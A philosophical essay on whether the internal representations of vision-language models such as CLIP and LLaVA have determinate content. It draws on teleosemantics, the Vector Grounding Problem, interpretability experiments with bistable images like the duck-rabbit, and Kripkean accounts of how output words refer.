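Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do. Their standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) uses this example to explain a basic version of the theory, in which the frog's inner state has the content that there is a fly if two conditions hold. First, the state is supposed to occur only when there is a fly, because this match helped earlier frogs survive and reproduce. Second, other states in the same system match other circumstances in the same way, such as flies in other places.

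This allows for error. A frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has made a mistake, because snapping at pellets never helped its ancestors. But the theory doesn't determine exactly what the frog's state is about. The ancestors survived because the state occurred when there was a small dark moving thing, because that thing was a fly, and because the fly was food. Bergman describes these candidates as ordered, since the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food.

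Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander prefer opposite ends of this order. For Millikan, the content is whatever the part of the animal that uses the state depends on to do its job, so the frog's state is about something like food. Neander objects that this makes contents far too specific. A male hoverfly that chases a female reproduces only if she is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's view he would seem to misrepresent any female that a bat is about to eat. David Papineau tried to limit the content to what the part that uses the state achieves on its own, which for the frog is catching flying insects. Bergman asks why that achievement isn't catching non-poisonous flying insects, given that nothing else in the frog checks for poison.

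Neander holds that the frog's state is about small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, and she finds it odd to call this an error. Her critics reply that the pattern of light on the frog's retina causes the state more directly than those things do, so she needs a reason not to count that pattern as the content.

None of these authors had CLIP in mind, but we can describe the history of the rabbit direction in the same way:

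1. A rabbit reflects light into a camera.
2. The camera records a pattern of pixels.
3. Someone who knows what the photograph shows writes a caption that includes "rabbit".
4. The encoder computes patch vectors in which the rabbit direction is active.
5. Later layers use these vectors to compute the summary vector.
6. The summary vector scores higher with this caption than with the others in the batch.
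7. Training keeps, or strengthens, the weights that produced this result.

Neander's approach favours the pattern in step 2, because the encoder receives nothing else on the list. Millikan's approach favours the condition required for step 6 to succeed, that the caption includes "rabbit". This condition also becomes too specific in the way Neander criticised, because success requires that no other caption in the batch fits the photograph better.

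The rabbit fits neither approach well. A frog needs the fly itself because it eats flies, whereas CLIP's training depends only on the match between pattern and word. The rabbit matters because it explains why the pattern and word go together. The argument that the rabbit is the best candidate, because without rabbits there would have been nothing to learn, relies on a principle that favours common causes. The frog case gives no particular support to that principle.

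Quine's candidates also remain, since every successful match that involved a rabbit also involved rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts. Captions like "two rabbits" reward an encoder for distinguishing one animal from two. This makes the boundaries of animals relevant but, as with Evans's white tails, does not rule out parts.

### The Vector Grounding Problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière are among the few philosophers who have applied such theories directly to AI models. Their Vector Grounding Problem is the question of how a model's vectors can be about things in the world without depending on the meanings people read into them. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding, and argue that only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about, would solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only referential grounding would solve it,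 but argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The system's internal states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information.

Training on images does not guarantee that a model meets these conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model that learns from millions of such recordings to predict what comes next. The model would connect the word "rabbit" with how rabbits look, but this would only connect some of its vectors with others, and it would still need something to connect any of them with actual rabbits.

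In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière judged that CLIP meets the first condition, because both photographs and captions result from people's interactions with the world. They saw no obvious way for it to meet the second. The immediate function of its vectors is to match images with captions, and success at that depends on how two pieces of data relate to each other. Many chatbots are trained further on people's rankings of answers, which depend partly on whether the answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives a model's states a function that depends on how the world is. So a chatbot that has never processed an image could meet both conditions even if CLIP does not.

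This verdict applies only to CLIP's kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière allowed in 2023 that models like GPT-4 could meet the second condition through tasks specified in the prompt, or through later training for truthfulness. In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add models that control robots, because training selects some of these models' states for leading to actions that work. They also warn that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts, so the rabbit direction might be about something we have no word for.

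How much later training can help fix the content of visual states depends on which parts of the model it changes. Because LLaVA's training kept CLIP fixed, a reward for true answers could have selected the visual tokens that the projection computes from CLIP's vectors, or later states in the language model, but not the vectors themselves. In a natively multimodal model, the same reward could affect every layer.

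The verdict on CLIP is in some tension with another of their arguments. They tentatively suggest that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may come to represent the board, because tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves. Tracking rabbits might equally be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. The cases do differ, since the rules of a game determine which moves are legal, whereas a photograph of a rabbit can have almost any caption. But the main reason for doubting that the direction is about rabbits is that it can be described as tracking a pattern of pixels, and the same kind of description applies to the game. The moves so far determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a pattern in the list of moves. If that is compatible with the model representing the board, it is hard to see why the pixel description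 should count against CLIP representing rabbits.

### The world, or what people believe about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) challenges the claim that language models meet the selection condition. It argues that the vectors of pre-trained language models represent co-occurrence statistics, that is, which words appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects the vectors towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers.

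The argument concerns language models, but its first half carries over to CLIP quite easily. The optimal score under the contrastive objective is also a co-occurrence statistic, although it relates images to captions instead of words to words. A camera records the light from a rabbit whatever anyone believes about rabbits, so images are a better source of information about the world than texts. This strengthens CLIP's claim to meet the first condition. But the challenge is about selection, and the captions determine what CLIP's training selects for. If everyone who wrote captions mistook hares for rabbits, training would reward CLIP for making the same mistake.

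The argument needs more adjustment for an encoder such as DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, so no one's beliefs about rabbits determine which of its states training preserves. At most, its vectors would represent statistics about which visual patterns occur together.

The second half of the challenge applies especially strongly to LLaVA, because the version of GPT-4 that wrote the text for LLaVA's second stage of training had no access to the photographs. In training, LLaVA's answers therefore counted as correct when they matched what GPT-4 had written from people's descriptions of the photographs.

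Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people who rate answers for truth are trying to reward true answers, and generally succeed. A model's states would then have the function of matching people's beliefs in order to match the facts. Bergman described the same sort of ordering of functions in the frog, and the dispute is over which function in the ordering determines the content. The reply is stronger when success depends on a physical outcome instead of a rater's beliefs. For example, whether a robot has picked up a toy rabbit doesn't depend on what anyone believes, although someone still had to decide that picking it up would count as success.

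### Accepting several contents

Bergman thinks that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy. Philosophers who agree about the frog's biology still disagree about whether its state represents flies, food or small dark things, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. The disagreement has limits, since nobody claims that the state represents distant helicopters. He compares the state to a vague word like "bald", which has no exact boundary but definitely doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair, and which people still use to communicate without trouble.

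Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes that an indeterminate state has several contents at once, and he calls the set of them its indeterminacy profile. Each content sets its own standard of correctness, so the frog that snaps at a pellet is right that there is a small dark moving thing and wrong that there is an insect. "Small dark thing" better explains what triggers the state, while "insect" better explains why the frog's behaviour makes sense. Bergman now doubts that vagueness is the same kind of thing, because a profile has a definite list of members and a vague word doesn't seem to have a definite list of possible meanings. He thinks the case for accepting indeterminacy doesn't need the comparison.

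The profile of the rabbit direction would include the pattern, the animal and the likely caption. A researcher studying the encoder's errors on unusual textures would naturally talk about the pattern, while a user who wanted to know what was on the lawn would talk about the animal. This would explain why each description seems right to someone. It would also support part 1 of the claim in an unusual way, since no fact would make any candidate the only right one, but the facts would settle which candidates belonged to the profile.

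A long profile is less attractive. Bergman admits that his basic theory counts the image on the frog's retina as a content, which almost nobody accepts, and he leaves open whether to tolerate this or amend the theory. He also faces artificial candidates, such as "insect before a certain date, or airgun pellet after it", which fit past successes as well as "insect" does. He suggests that teleosemantics may rely on a distinction between natural and artificial similarities that many other areas of philosophy need too. That distinction would also rule out reading the rabbit direction as "rabbit in a picture taken before training ended, or teapot in a later one". It would not obviously rule out rabbit stages, because the similarity between them seems natural enough.

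Human beliefs seem to have determinate contents, and Bergman attributes this to how people reason with them. Following Dretske, he imagines a frog that learns to ignore a small dark thing when it has just heard the pop of an airgun. If the frog's state were about small dark things, the frog would have learned to overlook some of them, yet it has become better at finding food. It makes more sense to say that the state was about food or flies all along. Using a state to guide many different actions also makes its content more determinate. The content can't come from the success of any one action, so it is whatever must be true for all of them to succeed.

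VLMs meet Bergman's requirements only in part. Many different cues can activate the rabbit direction, including ears, fur and outlines. But LLaVA's encoder stops learning before anyone uses it, so its content could still be a fixed list of such patterns. The language model uses the visual tokens for many tasks, such as writing a caption, counting the animals and answering whether the one on the left could eat a carrot. All these answers seem to depend on there being a rabbit. In LLaVA's training, however, they only had to agree with text derived from captions, so the content could instead be a condition about what people would write. The argument would support rabbit content more clearly in a model that kept learning from the results of its own actions.

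### Similar geometry

According to structural accounts, the content of a model's vectors depends on the relations among them. A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks correspond to distances between places. Likewise, the vector for rabbits might be about rabbits because it is close to the vector for hares, further from the one for dogs and far from the one for fire engines.

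Coelho Mollo and Millière review much evidence that models have such structure. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour words with their numerical colour codes, and it then produced fairly accurate codes for other colour words. In 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. They could convert vectors from one kind of model into the other with a linear mapping, and larger models matched better. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear mapping from a vision model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions. The matrix W in the first LLaVA is a mapping of this kind.

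The similarity between text-only and image-only models is impressive because they share no training data. The most likely explanation is that texts and images both reflect the world, or at least the parts of it that people choose to photograph and write about. This is evidence for the causal relations in Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition. But as they point out, philosophers have long known that matching structure is not enough for reference.

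The geometry of a model's vectors cannot by itself determine what they represent, partly because structural matches are too easy to find. Any collection with as many members as there are vectors can be paired with them at random. If we then call two members "close" when their vectors are close, the collection has the same structure as the vectors. Counting only natural relations, such as biological similarity, would rule out this arbitrary match, but symmetry can still leave content undetermined. If a model has vectors for the four points of the compass, we can swap east and west in the interpretation without changing the angle between any two directions, so the geometry alone cannot determine which vector is about east.

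Another experiment by Patel and Pavlick suggests how to deal with symmetry. They described positions in small grids to language models, using words such as "left" and "north". Given a few examples linking words to positions, the largest model could apply other direction words correctly, even when the whole grid had been rotated. Because the structure determined how the words were related, the examples only had to determine how they were oriented on the grid. In a VLM, image-caption pairs could serve as the examples.

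Enough training pairs would rule out many interpretations, such as one that swapped rabbits and fire engines. But every photograph that links the vector to rabbits also links it to rabbit stages, and rabbit stages resemble hare stages much as rabbits resemble hares. An interpretation that replaced every animal with its stages would therefore fit all the examples and leave the geometry unchanged.

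## Where a model settles on one reading of an image

If a model's visual state leaves open what the image shows but its caption does not, the model must come to favour one reading somewhere between the pixels and the caption. Researchers have looked for that point using bistable images, such as the duck-rabbit, which people can see in two incompatible ways. Most of this research studies how models handle ambiguity, so using it to decide whether a visual state has determinate content requires a further inference.

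### Captions for ambiguous pictures

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, tested twelve models on 29 bistable images. Most captions mentioned one reading at most. Every model that described the duck-rabbit favoured the duck, and most read the face-vase drawing as faces. Few mentioned the woman's age in the drawing that people see as either a young woman or an old one.

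The 2024 study examined only the models' outputs. When a model produces "duck", its encoder may have lost the rabbit reading, or the language model may have received both readings and used one. Agate tried to separate these possibilities in LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the 29 images from the 2024 study, 53 from a newer collection called AmbiBench, and one computer-drawn Necker cube, a wireframe cube that seems to face either up or down. The model produced 40 captions for each image, 3,320 in all, in response to neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?" A second language model sorted the captions by which reading they described.

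Agate describes three patterns. For 38 images, the captions clearly favoured one reading (default-dominant). For ten others, at least 95 per cent of the captions expressed neither reading, as in "a black-and-white line drawing of a person". Agate then gave the model a forced choice for these ten, such as "Is this a cube viewed from above or from below?", and the model always chose an answer. For each of seven images, at least 70 per cent of the answers favoured the same reading (force-dominant). For the other three, all Necker cubes, the answers split about evenly (force-balanced). The remaining 35 images fit none of these patterns.

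The prompt never reaches LLaVA's vision encoder, so the shift from a neutral description to a choice happened in the language model. But a model offered two answers will usually give one of them, even if the image vectors don't distinguish between them. Guessing would also produce the even split on the Necker cubes, and the lopsided answers could come from the picture or from a bias towards one of the two phrases.

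### Features for both readings

To see what the encoder contributes, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's patch vectors for 200,000 web images. The vectors came from layer 22, the layer LLaVA-1.6 uses. The autoencoder accounted for 93 per cent of their variation.

Agate then chose duck features and rabbit features using 26 pictures that clearly show a duck and 27 that clearly show a rabbit, most of them computer-generated. The measure was how well each feature separates the two sets. For a duck feature, this is:

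AUROC = P(a duck picture activates it more than a rabbit picture) + ½ × P(both activate it equally)

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. Agate kept features that scored at least 0.85 on pictures held out from the selection, and dropped any that were almost inactive on the animal they were supposed to detect. The remaining features also had to separate that animal from 10,000 random patches of ordinary images. Agate then pooled the best 15 features for each animal.

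Ties matter in this calculation because more than 99 per cent of the activations are exactly zero. An earlier version of the analysis ranked tied pictures by their order in the file. This produced 9,848 candidate rabbit features and 208 candidate duck features, and nearly all of the extra rabbit features were spurious. Agate corrected the error by giving tied pictures the same rank.

For each bistable image, Agate averaged the activation of each pool. The rabbit pool counted as active if

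R(image) > the median of R over the clear duck pictures

where R is the pool's average activation. The rule for the duck pool was the same with the animals exchanged. Agate repeated the procedure for five other kinds of picture:

| Kind of picture | Images | Both pools active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duck or rabbit | 12 | 12 |
| Necker cube | 14 | 13 |
| Young or old woman | 8 | 7 |
| Face hidden in a scene | 15 | 10 |
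| Faces or vase | 16 | 7 |
| Stairs seen from above or below | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 69 | 50 |

Both pools were active for 72 per cent of the images, but the threshold is low. Because it is a median, up to half of the clear duck pictures could count as activating the rabbit pool as well as the duck pool, which a clear duck would nearly always activate. By that standard, 7 out of 16 for the faces and the vase is unremarkable.

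The duck-rabbit result is harder to attribute to chance. If each of the twelve images had an even chance of activating both pools, all twelve would do so about once in 4,096 attempts. This assumes the images are independent, although several may be versions of the same drawing. Ambiguous drawings may also activate features differently from realistic pictures of animals in ponds and fields, regardless of what the drawings depict. Clear ducks and clear rabbits drawn in the same style would have been a better comparison.

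### Different places in the picture

Agate averaged over the whole image, so the results don't show whether any single patch activated both pools. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* applied the logit lens to visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that some yielded "bird" and others yielded "rabbit", in different parts of the drawing. Setting the tokens for one animal to zero reduced the probability of the corresponding word almost to zero. A red circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely.

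The scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rose sharply from about layer 20 of the language model and competed until the final output. This model therefore seems to settle on one reading late, perhaps only when it produces the word.

The caption usually keeps to that reading. The researchers generated 50 new duck-rabbit images, partly in case the models had memorised the famous one, and asked them to list every animal in each picture. Even at the rotation where the two animals were about equally likely, captions naming more than one animal received only about 10 per cent of the probability, compared with at least 98 per cent for matched pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side.

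### Steering the captions

Agate also tried to change the captions by adding a direction to CLIP's patch vectors:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original vector, v is the average of the directions for the 15 features in a pool, and α sets the strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 16. Agate generated one caption per image at each strength and discounted strengths that made the captions much less fluent.

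Without steering, 11 of the 12 captions for the duck-rabbit images expressed the duck reading. With steering in the rabbit direction, two of the 12 expressed the rabbit reading at the lowest strength and four at the highest, which is the 33 per cent Agate reports. A rise from two captions to four is too small to rule out chance. Agate also did not test random directions, so a push of the same size in any direction might have had a similar effect.

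For hidden faces, steering towards the face raised the share of face captions from 30 to 60 per cent, but steering towards the background left the share of background captions unchanged at 50 per cent.

For the young-or-old-woman figure, no caption gave either reading at any strength of the added direction, although both pools were active in all seven images. Agate concludes that the choice between readings happens after the vision encoder. The added direction did reach the language model, since at the highest strength a caption described exaggerated eyelashes and a feathery hair accessory.

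A simpler explanation for the failure is that steering might have changed how the model represented the woman's age without causing the captions to mention it. Panagopoulou and colleagues found that captions for this drawing seldom mention her age. A better test would add the "old" direction and then ask whether the woman is young or old. If the answers changed, the encoder's vectors would be influencing the choice after all.

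Agate also classifies these images inconsistently. Its abstract describes them as force-balanced, but its detailed results place four of them in the force-dominant group. The steering experiment did not include the Necker cubes, the only images whose forced answers split evenly.

A failed intervention is weak evidence. Agate cites an estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of the features in CLIP autoencoders are reliably steerable, and *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that steering selected CLIP patches failed. The change of prompt is better evidence that LLaVA's language model partly determines which reading of the image LLaVA settles on.

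### When the question comes before the image

In most language models, each position receives information only from earlier positions. LLaVA usually puts the image before the question, so the question cannot change the vectors at the image positions unless that order is reversed.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They made pictures of three coloured shapes and put a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" before each picture. They then trained probes on the visual tokens covering one shape to predict whether the question was about that shape. Probe accuracy was at chance (50 per cent) in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers.

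The probe might have picked up something about the picture alone, so Song and colleagues trained other probes on the same pictures with the question removed or replaced by a description, either of the shapes in the picture or of shapes that were absent. All these probes stayed at chance in every layer. The difference therefore came from the question, and mentioning the shapes was not enough to produce it.

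Song and colleagues also extracted a direction that marks a shape as relevant. Adding it to the model's representation of a blue cross made the model count two green shapes when there was only one. Such interventions worked on about 60 per cent of counting questions and nearly always in the other tasks. They also worked on photographs.

In later layers, prompting the model to focus on shape or colour also strengthened the direction for that property of each object. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's vectors partway through the language model, the model's confidence in the right answer fell.

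In these models, therefore, the visual state for a picture changes with the question. A theory that ties content to use might assign different contents to the vectors for the same white rabbit depending on whether the question was about its colour or its shape. But the experiments used unambiguous shapes, and the questions changed which object or property mattered, not what kind of thing an object was.

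One could extend the experiment by asking "Is this a rabbit?" before showing the duck-rabbit, then measuring whether the rabbit direction grows stronger at the image positions. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* tested verbal cues, such as "It starts with 'r'", in LLaVA. The cues worked mainly through the text positions, and changes in how those positions attended to the image explained only about 3 per cent of the effect.

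### Information that the answer does not use

A model's answer can be less precise than its visual states. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a shape in one picture and asked models to find the same shape among four in another. They compared the models' answers with those from a direct method, which picked the shape whose visual tokens were most similar to the marked shape's.

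Qwen3VL-8B answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time with familiar shapes such as stars and circles, and comparing the tokens gave the right answer every time. With randomly generated squiggles, the model was right 57.1 per cent of the time, while comparing the tokens gave the right answer 86.1 per cent of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced its score on the squiggles to 37.7 per cent, apparently because it relied on inaccurate verbal descriptions.

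Shahgir and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a model has a name for what it is matching. In real photographs, the gap was smaller for parts with well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, than for parts without them. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles narrowed the gap considerably. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, so names help but are not necessary.

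An informal experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, described in a forum post, found a similar gap in answers about whether an object is present. It used Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a vector would affect each word's chance of appearing in the output, immediately or later, averaged over many inputs. For each visual token, the lens ranks the 32,000 items in the model's vocabulary.

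The names of objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The name of an absent object had a median rank of 430, or 111 if the question mentioned it. Yet when the author showed the model 39 pictures without a lamp and asked whether each contained one, the model answered yes every time. When the author asked instead whether the picture showed, for example, a lamp or a dog, the model was right in 77 of 78 cases, counting "Dalmatian" as "dog". The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones, so the finding does not depend on the newer method.

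The author could also change what the model described. Exchanging the directions for "dog" and "cat" made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. But exchanging "car" and "plane" made it describe a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it. This kind of intervention can add a second object without removing the first, so a new word in the caption does not show that the model has reinterpreted the original object.

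A model's internal states can also carry information about whether a question is ambiguous. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What is the man holding?" about pictures with several men. A linear classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's vector at the end of the prompt identified ambiguous questions with 77.2 per cent accuracy on one set and 93.8 per cent on another, where guessing would score 50. On the first set, the three models tested almost never generated a question about which person was meant unless instructed to.

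None of these gaps shows that a visual state has indeterminate content. The squiggle example seems to count against the claim about VLMs, since the visual tokens distinguish shapes that the model confuses in its answer. In the example of the man in the question, the problem is which person a phrase refers to, and the visual representation of each person might still be definite.

The evidence from inside models also comes from fairly small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Agate used one model and one training run of the autoencoder, and some features can change from run to run. Several of the studies are preprints, and the Jacobian-lens experiment covered only 13 object categories.

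Public evidence about the leading closed models seems to be limited to their answers, because outside researchers cannot record the activations. *Seeing is not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, with questions like "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. On the main set of pictures, the models gave a single answer at least 95 per cent of the time. When the models had to list the cars first, Gemini-3.1-Pro handled the ambiguity properly in 89 per cent of cases, but Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in only 15 per cent. This behaviour resembles that of the smaller models, but it does not show whether the same internal processes produce it.

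### What two active pools could mean

If the duck-rabbit activates both duck features and rabbit features in CLIP, there are at least four ways to describe those activations. One is that the encoder's state could have indeterminate content, which the language model then makes determinate.

The encoder may have two determinate contents at once, one about a duck and one about a rabbit. If so, removing the duck features should weaken "duck" and leave "rabbit" intact, and removing the rabbit features should do the reverse. The separate patches that *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* found in LLaVA fit this description well. The two contents could still concern either one animal or two. When asked how many objects were in the picture, the LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of 0.88 to 0.99 for the duck-rabbit images and "2" a similar probability for the matched pictures with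 two animals.

To find out what caused these answers, the researchers copied single visual tokens from the two-animal pictures into the ambiguous ones. A few tokens made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its list with "and". So the language model seems to treat duck and rabbit as alternative identities for one object. CLIP's vectors might not determine whether there is one object or two.

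A determinate disjunction would be a single state with the content "duck or rabbit", which would be correct for either animal and incorrect for a horse. Evidence for it would be a feature that responds equally to clear ducks, clear rabbits and the ambiguous drawing, but not to other animals, and that makes the words "duck" and "rabbit" both more likely. Agate kept only features that separate ducks from rabbits, so it would have discarded any such feature. Its failure to report one is therefore no evidence that none exists.

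The activations might also be graded evidence, with their strengths reflecting how likely each animal is. In that case, later layers should weigh them against other information roughly as probability theory requires:

odds of rabbit to duck, given image and cue = [P(image | rabbit) / P(image | duck)] × odds of rabbit to duck, given the cue

This assumes that, once the animal is known, the cue gives no further information about the image. If the drawing fits both animals equally well, the ratio in brackets is 1, and a cue that makes rabbits four times as likely as ducks raises the probability of "rabbit" to 80 per cent. If the picture is clearly a duck and the ratio is 1 to 100, the same cue raises that probability to only about 4 per cent.

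LLaVA-1.5-7B behaves somewhat like this. Cues about the first letter of the animal's name raised the probability of the suggested animal to 0.23–0.43 for the ambiguous images, but only to 0.03–0.05 for pictures that showed just the other animal. Rotating the famous drawing also shifted the balance of "bird" and "rabbit" patches roughly in line with the balance of the two words. A stricter test would check whether the features' strength matches how often similar images actually show each animal.

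Activation patterns alone could not establish that a representation's content is indeterminate. The strongest evidence for it would be a single feature, with no separate parts for duck and rabbit, that the language model used as "duck" after some prompts and as "rabbit" after others. That feature could still be described as having a determinate content, either "duck or rabbit" or something neutral between the two animals. Deciding between these descriptions would also require a theory of content.

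If anything, Agate's result counts against indeterminacy between duck and rabbit. The pools are labelled by which animal they respond to more, so anyone who reports that both were active has already treated each pool as being about one animal and not the other. The labels may be wrong, since a feature for water could be mistaken for a duck feature if the ducks were more often shown on ponds. But if the labels are right, the existing evidence is best described as showing two settled contents, whose strengths may reflect how much evidence there is for each.

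### Why the duck does not help with rabbit parts

Even a complete explanation of how models handle the duck-rabbit would not answer Quine's question of whether a representation refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. Agate could look for separate duck and rabbit features because some pictures show a duck without a rabbit, but every picture of a rabbit also shows undetached rabbit parts.

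The object count comes closer to Quine's question, because a rabbit is one animal but has many parts. A model that answers "1" is evidently not counting ears and feet. But the model was asked about "objects", and the visual tokens that affected the count were mostly different from those that yielded "bird" or "rabbit". So the answer is weak evidence about what the rabbit tokens represent. Someone who thinks the rabbit tokens represent parts could also count all the parts of one animal as one, just as Williams counts all the stages of one rabbit as one.

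## How the output word can refer determinately

The word "rabbit" in a caption might refer to rabbits without getting its reference from the visual tokens. Someone who has never seen an okapi can ask whether okapis eat leaves. The question is about okapis because other English speakers have already given the word its reference. A VLM might use "rabbit" in a similar way. The argument has four premises:

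1. The string "rabbit" in the caption is an occurrence of the English word "rabbit".
2. The way English speakers use that word makes it refer to rabbits and to nothing else.
3. In producing the word, the model continues the speakers' practice of using it.
4. When something continues a practice of using a word, the word keeps its reference, whatever internal states led to its production.

If all four premises are true, "rabbit" in the caption refers to rabbits, even if nothing determines whether the vectors are about rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Most philosophers who have discussed them were writing about text-only language models. Their arguments extend easily to a general noun in a caption, but less easily to a phrase about one particular animal in a photograph.

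### Reference without knowledge

Premise 4 relies on Saul Kripke's account of names. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates it with Martha, who has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she repeats this, or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false. So her beliefs can't connect the name to him. On Kripke's account, someone first gives a name to its bearer, and speakers then pass the name along a chain. Martha joined the chain when she learned the name.

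Kripke treated words for natural kinds similarly. Someone applies "gold" to a sample, and the word then refers to whatever is the same substance as nearly all of the sample. Koch extends the account to animal kinds such as tigers and, following Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, to social kinds such as money. "Rabbit" fits the account well, since people used the word for centuries without knowing what makes an animal a rabbit.

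Koch's claim is about semantic reference, which is what a word refers to in a language. Speaker's reference is what a person means to talk about. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who points out a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She means the wolfhound, but the word "deerhound" still applies to a different breed. If a VLM has no intentions, it may never mean one animal rather than another, but its words could still have semantic reference.

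### Can a model join the chain?

Kripke required people who learn a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark starts a new practice. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, so they can't meet this requirement as it stands. He argues that the intention matters only because it secures continuity between earlier and later uses, and that a model's design secures this continuity in another way. Training adjusts the model to use words as they are used in its training texts, and the model cannot decide to give a word a new reference.

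Koch also thinks people need the intention only when they first learn a name. After that, it is enough that they don't intend to use the name differently, and a model without intentions meets this condition automatically. Green disagrees, arguing that if a speaker sincerely said she had not intended to refer to anyone by "Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him.

Green also objects to Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from, because people do not seem to learn words by building vectors from statistics, and a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that his claim is about what engineers build models to do, and that the mechanism may be quite different from the human one. He adds that speakers need not be able to perceive what they refer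 to, which was the point of Kripke's account. Both replies seem right, and the beach ball objection is even weaker against a VLM, which receives images.

In LLaVA's case, the chain includes another model, because GPT-4 wrote much of the text for the second stage of training. On Koch's account, the output word can still refer, provided that GPT-4 itself continued the human practice.

Green reaches the same conclusion as Koch using J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. A speaker performs a phatic act by uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar, with or without understanding them. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would contain no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar,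 so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. This argument covers words such as "every" and "might", which Koch's chains do not obviously explain. A caption needs some words of this sort, such as the "a" in "a white rabbit", which doesn't refer to any kind of thing.

Koch objects that phatic acts require intentions too. A speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not uttered the word "go". Koch also denies that grammatical competence is enough for reference. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, someone has that name, he has not referred to that person.

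This example does show that Green's account is incomplete. Something must connect the sound with a particular community's word, and the obvious candidate is that the speaker or model got the word from that community. If Green adds this condition, the made-up name is no longer a problem, but the account then differs little from Koch's for nouns. The same condition supports premise 1. A model's "rabbit" is the English word because the model learned it from English texts, whereas a random letter generator that printed the same six letters would not have produced the word.

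### Consumers and designers

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that much of the debate has used the wrong theories, because philosophers have asked whether models meet the conditions for contentful mental states. He thinks that a model trained only to predict words probably does not meet them, but that its words can still be meaningful because theories of language set different conditions.

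Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's later account of names, among other theories. On this account, a community maintains a body of information about a named thing. Producers deal with the thing directly, can recognise it, and add to the information. Consumers use the name by drawing on what producers have contributed. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod considers a version without this requirement and concludes that language models can be consumers but never producers.

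VLMs are harder to classify. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her rabbit, Clover, and the model reports that one ear is torn. If nobody had noticed the tear, the model has added to the information about Clover, as a producer would. But the user had to tell the model which rabbit this was, and it may not recognise Clover in the next photograph, so the model seems to be somewhere between a producer and a consumer.

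Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language. Broadly, Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that its meaning depends on this history. Grindrod emphasises that on her theory, as on Evans's, individual speakers rely on a system that already has meaning. Millikan's ideas could therefore give different results for the word and for the rabbit direction in CLIP, because the direction's history consists of matching images with captions, while the word's history includes centuries of people talking about rabbits.

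*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses a case close to that of a determinate output with less determinate inner states. A bank's neural network gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, although the final score represents her creditworthiness. Lucie doubts that meaningless calculations can add up to a meaningful result. The bank's claim is stronger than part 1 of the claim about VLMs, which allows the inner states some content.

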